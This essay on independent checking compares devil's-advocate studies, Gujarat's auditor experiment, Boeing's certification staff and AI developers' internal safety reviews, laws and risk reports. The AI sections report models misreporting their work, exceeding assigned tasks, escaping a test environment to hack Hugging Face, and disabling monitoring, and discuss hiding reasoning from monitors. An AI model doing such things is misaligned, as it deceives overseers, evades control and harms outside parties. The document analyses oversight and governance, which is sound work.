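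Older research is more favorable to the devil's advocate. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) pooled the results of earlier studies to settle a dispute among business strategy researchers. In dialectical inquiry, the critic offers a full rival plan instead of only attacking the first one. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

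Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible. Schwenk found that an appointed critic is better than no critic, and Nemeth found that an appointed critic is worse than a sincere one.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested both kinds of dissent on 201 employees and managers, measuring whether groups that had made a preliminary choice then sought mainly information that supported it. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. This was partly because people who disagreed were less confident in their choice.

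Real and assigned dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two options, to see whether they would keep funding a failing one. Groups were less inclined to do so when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may have made people feel freer to press doubts they already had.

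*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) suggests why even mistaken dissent can help. In a hidden profile, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and the best choice becomes apparent only when the group combines them. In the study, groups that agreed at the start hardly ever found that choice, while groups that disagreed did significantly better, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively. This was true even when none of their members had favoured the right answer.

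These groups were unlike an army because their members had no careers at stake in the decision, and playing a role for an hour or so is different from working in an office with its own researchers. Nemeth thinks a more serious exercise can come close to sincere dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes people spending several days writing pages on why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about them. The Israeli unit's papers were closer to this than to a student playing a part, so the experiments may understate what such a unit can do.

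### How the role becomes a ritual

In the hidden-profile experiments, dissent helped by making people argue, even when the dissenter was wrong. A paper that goes to every senior decision-maker but requires no reply can't have this effect. The Israeli unit had the right to send papers, but it would have been more useful if the recipients had been required to reply with either the evidence that would change their minds or a precaution they would take in the meantime. For example, generals could have posted more soldiers at the Gaza fence for a month without believing that an attack was likely, and the burden would have been small compared with the harm the attack did.

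An appointed critic can also look for colleagues who already have doubts. Sergeant V had the evidence but no seniority, while the head of the devil's advocate unit had a way to reach the government. A joint warning from them would have been harder to dismiss as imagination or as a devil's advocate just doing the job.

Van Riper was appointed to disagree and did so sincerely, which the experiments suggest is a good combination, and he found a weakness in ten minutes. But the command whose concepts he was attacking also ran the game and wrote the official report, so it could change the rules midway and then describe the result. In a fair version, the controllers could have intervened as often as the timetable required, provided they logged each intervention as it happened and drew no conclusions about the concepts from anything they had scripted. The same rule would suit an AI developer that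 asks its own staff to attack a risk report before publication.

A critic appointed only for show can be worse than none, because the organisation can then claim that its plan survived a challenge. Kernan's promise that the enemy could win was the best reason to trust a Blue victory, but his controllers stopped keeping that promise while the newspaper reports of it remained.

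## Checkers paid by the firm they check: Gujarat's pollution auditors and Boeing's certification staff

A devil's advocate earns the same salary whatever he writes, but in most industries the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

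In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

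Auditors needed technical degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but the visits and laboratory tests would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

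### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

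Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited a random 20% of the sites unannounced and measured the same pollutants again, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had about an 11% chance of avoiding every re-measurement.

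In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there.

### Readings just under the limit

A plant's boiler chimney may emit at most 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges measured, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

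| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. If the cluster had come from plants cleaning up only as much as they had to, it would have appeared in both sets of readings. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who skips the measurement can write down a number just under the limit for a clean plant as easily as for a dirty one, so some plants were probably paying for reports that made them look dirtier than they were.

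Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. About 30% of plants filed no audit each year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that didn't, the reduction was about two-thirds.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the new system did more than attract better auditors.

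### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than plants in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre that helped run the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%.

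The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

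The average also depends on a few plants under the old system that had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers kept the original figure because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also dirty. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

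### Which parts mattered

The sample was too small to test each part of the new system, such as random assignment or the fixed fee, separately. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else may have changed at the same time. The evidence on re-measurement is weaker, but audit firms did report more accurately at plants under the old system when the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients.

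The higher fee can't have been enough by itself. Doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. An auditor interested only in money would have taken the larger fee and kept inventing the numbers, unless he feared getting caught. Research in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, also found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

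Who pays also seems to matter in finance. The researchers cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. But a market can also reward honesty. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices.

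The parts of the new system probably reinforced each other. Auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-measurements, if plants had continued to choose them. And if randomly assigned auditors had received the old fee, they could not have afforded the laboratory tests.

The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed an expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones chosen by their clients, and that the old system was an unfairly bad baseline. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The complaint about novelty is reasonable, but Gujarat really used the old system, and no one could have worked out the size of the effect from common sense. The blog granted that the study helped overcome resistance inside the board.

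### The part that Gujarat left out

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which came only in 2015. Auditors now receive a fixed fee, and software assigns them at random so that neither plants nor officials can choose them. But as of 2019, nobody was re-measuring pollution on site. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions.

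Leaving out re-measurement could undo much of the benefit. A plant can still offer its randomly assigned auditor a bribe, and the auditor would run little risk in accepting it. The experiment did not test the reform without re-measurement.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar systems but changed nothing. India adopted national audit rules in 2025, which include random assignment of auditors, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). The rules also bar auditors from projects in which they have a financial or professional interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs repeat audits by regulators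 and a pooled fee, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

Gujarat's auditors worked for firms separate from the ones they audited. United States law, however, lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate inspections, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people, including a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing has a unit of such employees, who are paid by Boeing but act for the FAA when they approve something. The FAA (2026) describes the unit as "an independent group within the company".

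The FAA has to certify the design of a new model before it enters service, and may let the unit approve parts of that design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it is safe to operate, which the FAA can let the unit issue.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

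In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain then reported the warnings he had seen but not the switches that had saved the flight. The next day another crew countered the same fault more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 MCAS caused the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people aboard.

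The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but much of its staff had an outdated understanding of it. Boeing had first presented it as a system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed later told government investigators that they had not known.

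Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It did not tell the FAA that in a simulator test, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, with a result Boeing classed as "catastrophic". Its safety analysis had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

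The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the rules were flawed if a dangerous aircraft could comply with them. Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Republican-led inquiry by Senate Commerce Committee staff was also critical. It found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

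### Pressure on the people who sign

The House investigators also obtained a survey from November 2016, when the FAA was still certifying the MAX. In it, Boeing asked employees who did certification work whether they had felt undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39% said they had, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The survey gave Boeing evidence before the first crash that many of its checkers did not feel independent. It can't show that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS, and employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* reported that the House staff's preliminary findings described an inherent conflict of interest for Boeing workers who certify on the FAA's behalf.

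### The case for delegation

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A government engineer seeing a new flight-control system for the first time may also miss a fault that its designers would notice. The Department of Transportation's inspector general acknowledged that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record, and the agency did so while delegating a great deal of work.

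The staff shortage is also a reason for caution, because somebody has to supervise the delegates. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approve designs and was still short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). More FAA engineers would not have been enough either if Boeing had kept telling them about the old version of MCAS.

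### The reform of 2020 and the panel of 2024

Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, after the MAX had been grounded for 20 months. The new law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. It let the FAA approve or reject each employee a company picks for its certification unit, and made it illegal for the company's managers to interfere with these employees' work. It also required the FAA to assign safety advisers these employees could consult.

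The law also required a panel of outside experts to review how manufacturers use delegation. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that some remained, especially in decisions about pay and temporary layoffs. It also found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

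The Gujarat experiment took control of auditors' pay away from the firms they audited. Congress instead left the checkers on Boeing's payroll and tried to protect them by banning interference with their work. Such a ban works best when interference is easy to recognise. An engineer who gets a smaller raise after refusing to sign may never be able to prove why, and one who expects this may sign without being told to.

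Copying the experiment exactly would not work for aircraft, because an engineer assigned at random for three days a year could not learn a flight-control system. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for complex fields in which auditors need time to get to know a client. Manufacturers could, for instance, pay into a fund that the FAA used to hire engineers and assign them to a company for several years. The FAA could introduce re-measurement without changing anyone's employer if its own engineers repeated a random sample of the unit's approvals from the original data. AI evaluators also need time to get to know a developer, and it matters who pays them.

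### Boeing regains the final check

In January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX had a mid-air emergency because four key bolts were missing. The FAA's head at the time conceded that the agency's oversight had been "too lenient", according to Aviación al Día (2025). AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reported that the FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025.

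At that point the FAA was still issuing the airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX and 787 itself. It had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. In September 2025 it began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing the certificates. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. In February 2026 its administrator, Bryan Bedford, still wanted more progress before handing over the rest of the work (Lee, 2026). On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to certify all its finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called the progress behind the decision crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production.

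The FAA based this decision on eight months in which its inspectors and Boeing's found comparable production quality. The alternating weeks were a sensible test because both groups were checking aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and they had good reason to be strict while the company was trying to win back its authority. The two groups also examined different aircraft, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same chimneys as the auditors. Ongoing surprise re-inspections would show whether Boeing's staff stay as strict now that the comparison is over.

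The test also covered only finished aircraft. An inspector in 2018 could have correctly confirmed that every 737 MAX matched its approved design, even though that design had MCAS relying on a single sensor.

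## Review bodies inside AI developers and their duties in law

The people who judge whether an AI model is safe to release mostly work for the company that built it, just as Boeing's certification staff work for Boeing. Unlike Boeing's staff, they don't act for a regulator, and the company largely decides who reviews a model and who can overrule the reviewers.

### Who reviews a model before release

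AI developers describe their procedures in safety frameworks, public documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 of these frameworks.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff describe their test results in a capabilities report and the planned protections in a safeguards report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and they may decide without the group's involvement. The board can overrule the leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware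 obtained a commitment that this committee could halt a release.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, its reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some directors. The officer approved releases and also oversaw compliance with the policy, so Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or check them. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. It also has internal critics who review its risk reports.

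Google DeepMind's framework mentions governance reviews but is vague about who carries them out. The company has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which in 2023 dealt mostly with its ethical principles. Outsiders can't easily tell who at the company could overrule whom.

These arrangements can change quickly. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

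OpenAI's reviewers sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first time the company had given a model that rating. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, although customers also learned from it how capable the model was.

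### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning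 it gave up on tasks less often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence with safety. A model that has learned to push past obstacles may well also continue when it lacks permission.

Jain explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, but it is unclear from press accounts who made it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, or the leaders may have decided before the group met. The accounts also don't identify the two evaluations or give the scores. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI wrote down a minimum score before the tests, because a company that sets the minimum after seeing the results can choose one that supports the decision it wants.

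The case shows that internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, when it would surely have preferred to show a new product. But it also had some commercial reason to hold the model back, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. In July its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that another agent got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, though OpenAI said this was a different model. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers badly wanted.

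OpenAI shelved the release but plans to keep refining the model. A review before release does not address the risks of using a model inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. OpenAI's November document accordingly describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### The case for internal audit

Companies in other industries, particularly finance, often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists help, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

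Board members need this help because most work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett mentions OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it is hard to know whether an internal auditor would have changed anything.

His argument about incentives is stronger. When he wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all promised to pause if their safeguards were too weak for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend their meetings, interview them and read their documents. Auditors could also receive complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers, and pass those complaints to the board without making sensitive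 information public.

An internal auditor could catch selective reporting, too, by comparing a published benchmark score with the log of every run.

Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He also concedes that audits would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks an auditor who found flaws in the tests could have added weeks or months.

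### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices a developer would face. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or how the company makes decisions.

| Subject of the audit | Typical question | How long findings stay valid | Cost and disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
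| Model | Do the tests of dangerous capabilities measure what they should? | Shortest | High |
| Surrounding systems | Would monitoring catch misuse in practice? | Longer | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Longest | Low |

A company on a budget will be tempted to audit only its governance, which mostly requires interviews and document reviews. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing the credit bureau Equifax. It had documented its risks and its policies for handling incidents but left known software flaws unpatched, and hackers broke in through them in 2017. However, Gomez and colleagues include the honesty of a company's public disclosures under governance, so a governance audit could cover benchmark claims.

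Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year. AI developers release major models about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and auditing more often after serious incidents. Short reviews of six to eight weeks could deal with unexpected problems, and software could check some systems continuously.

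They favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Only employees would then need to see the most sensitive material, such as the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). Auditors would also need interviews and incident records, because written procedures describe only what people are supposed to do.

Schuett raises two objections to his own proposal: few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. A developer could address the shortage by recruiting auditors from its safety team, but this makes the independence problem worse, because they may check controls they helped design unless they have to wait before auditing their old work. Outside specialists help with both problems, but the company still chooses them, as the factories in Gujarat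 chose their auditors.

These objections seem to me good reasons to add outside review to internal audit, not to abandon internal audit. A more basic limit is that internal auditors, unlike the submarine force's technical authority, have no veto. They can only report their findings to the board, which may not want to hear them.

### How researchers have scored the companies

Stelling and colleagues wrote their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the company didn't mention a subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

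| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole framework | 33% | 34% | 20% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 12% | 20% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, and Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit, at 50%. A company that adopted the best commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. This suggests that most companies could promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

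The scores measure written promises, which a developer may not keep. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual technical document, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing the results such a document reports. The draft also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published a month later, no longer contained them.

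SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with SaferAI. It also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score. Other raters have ranked companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

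In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 yes-or-no questions to score the companies on these commitments, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

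A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights. Apple also had only five months between signing in July 2024 and the cutoff. OpenAI scored 83% here and 33% from SaferAI largely because the methods differ. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for adequate evidence that a company had done something, while SaferAI compared the company's promises with an ideal.

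Wang and colleagues advise governments to make commitments specific and to require companies to show how they have kept them. This advice applies equally to the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

### What the statutes cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

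The ban therefore covers capability claims only when the capability is dangerous. A developer who knowingly understated how much a model could help make a biological weapon would probably violate the ban, but one who inflated a coding score would not.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them a way to report anonymously. The provision does not cover a salesperson who knows that a benchmark score is inflated, though California's general whistleblower law may protect a salesperson who reports a suspected violation of another law.

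Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for this industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that California companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law sets no minimum standard for a framework's content. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since a developer that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break its promise. The law is more demanding about models that a company uses internally. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These duties may also apply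 to a shelved model that staff still use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. It too covers safety but not ordinary sales claims.

California also adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. An audit's effect on honest reporting depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its safety framework will see the tests of dangerous capabilities, but has little reason to ask how many runs a coding score in a launch post is based on.

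The European Union comes closer to covering capability claims in general. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including their evaluation results. The EU can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a regulator's request. But the rule on misleading answers covers only what a company tells the regulator, not its advertising.

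Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether their risk management is adequate and reporting the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues present an internal audit department as a way to meet this duty, though the code doesn't require one. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models.

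### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on older and broader laws, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and he called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

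According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, so an overstated safety claim could break the law even if the company believed it. The law can also apply to inflated sales claims, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

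OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address it, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

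This partly answers the charge of carelessness, but not the charge of deception, because a company can share a problem with its rivals and still describe its own controls too favourably. But the state will have to identify particular statements and show that they were misleading, which may be hard if they were as general as a promise of strict controls.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's openness. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, while Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Yet some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

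## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

A risk report sets out an AI developer's argument and evidence about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic published its first in October 2025. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, has reviewed these reports with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but has often found Anthropic's reasons too weak.

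### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report as practice for duties it expected to take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) asked whether the Claude models then in use might pursue harmful aims of their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low, though not quite negligible.

No single test can establish this, so a risk report relies on a chain of claims. One claim in the pilot was that Claude Opus 4, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, could not hide that reasoning on complex tasks. If the model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down, testers who read its reasoning should find any harmful intentions, and a monitoring system can look for them too. The claim therefore supported two others, that the model had little inclination to do harm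 and that monitors would notice if it tried.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticised this claim for being imprecise about which tasks it covered. METR also doubted that the claim held for simple thoughts, such as the thought that a task is probably a test, because a model needs hardly any written reasoning for those. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making it obvious. It considered this unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had shown no sign of it, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

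METR saw drafts of the report both with and without redactions. It asked about the arguments in them and obtained more nonpublic evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. This probably made the report better, but it also makes it hard for a reader to tell which faults METR caught. (For later reports, METR published separate reviews of the original and the revised versions.)

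METR also assessed whether Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions, and whether the public version accurately showed where text was missing. On balance, it was satisfied on both counts.

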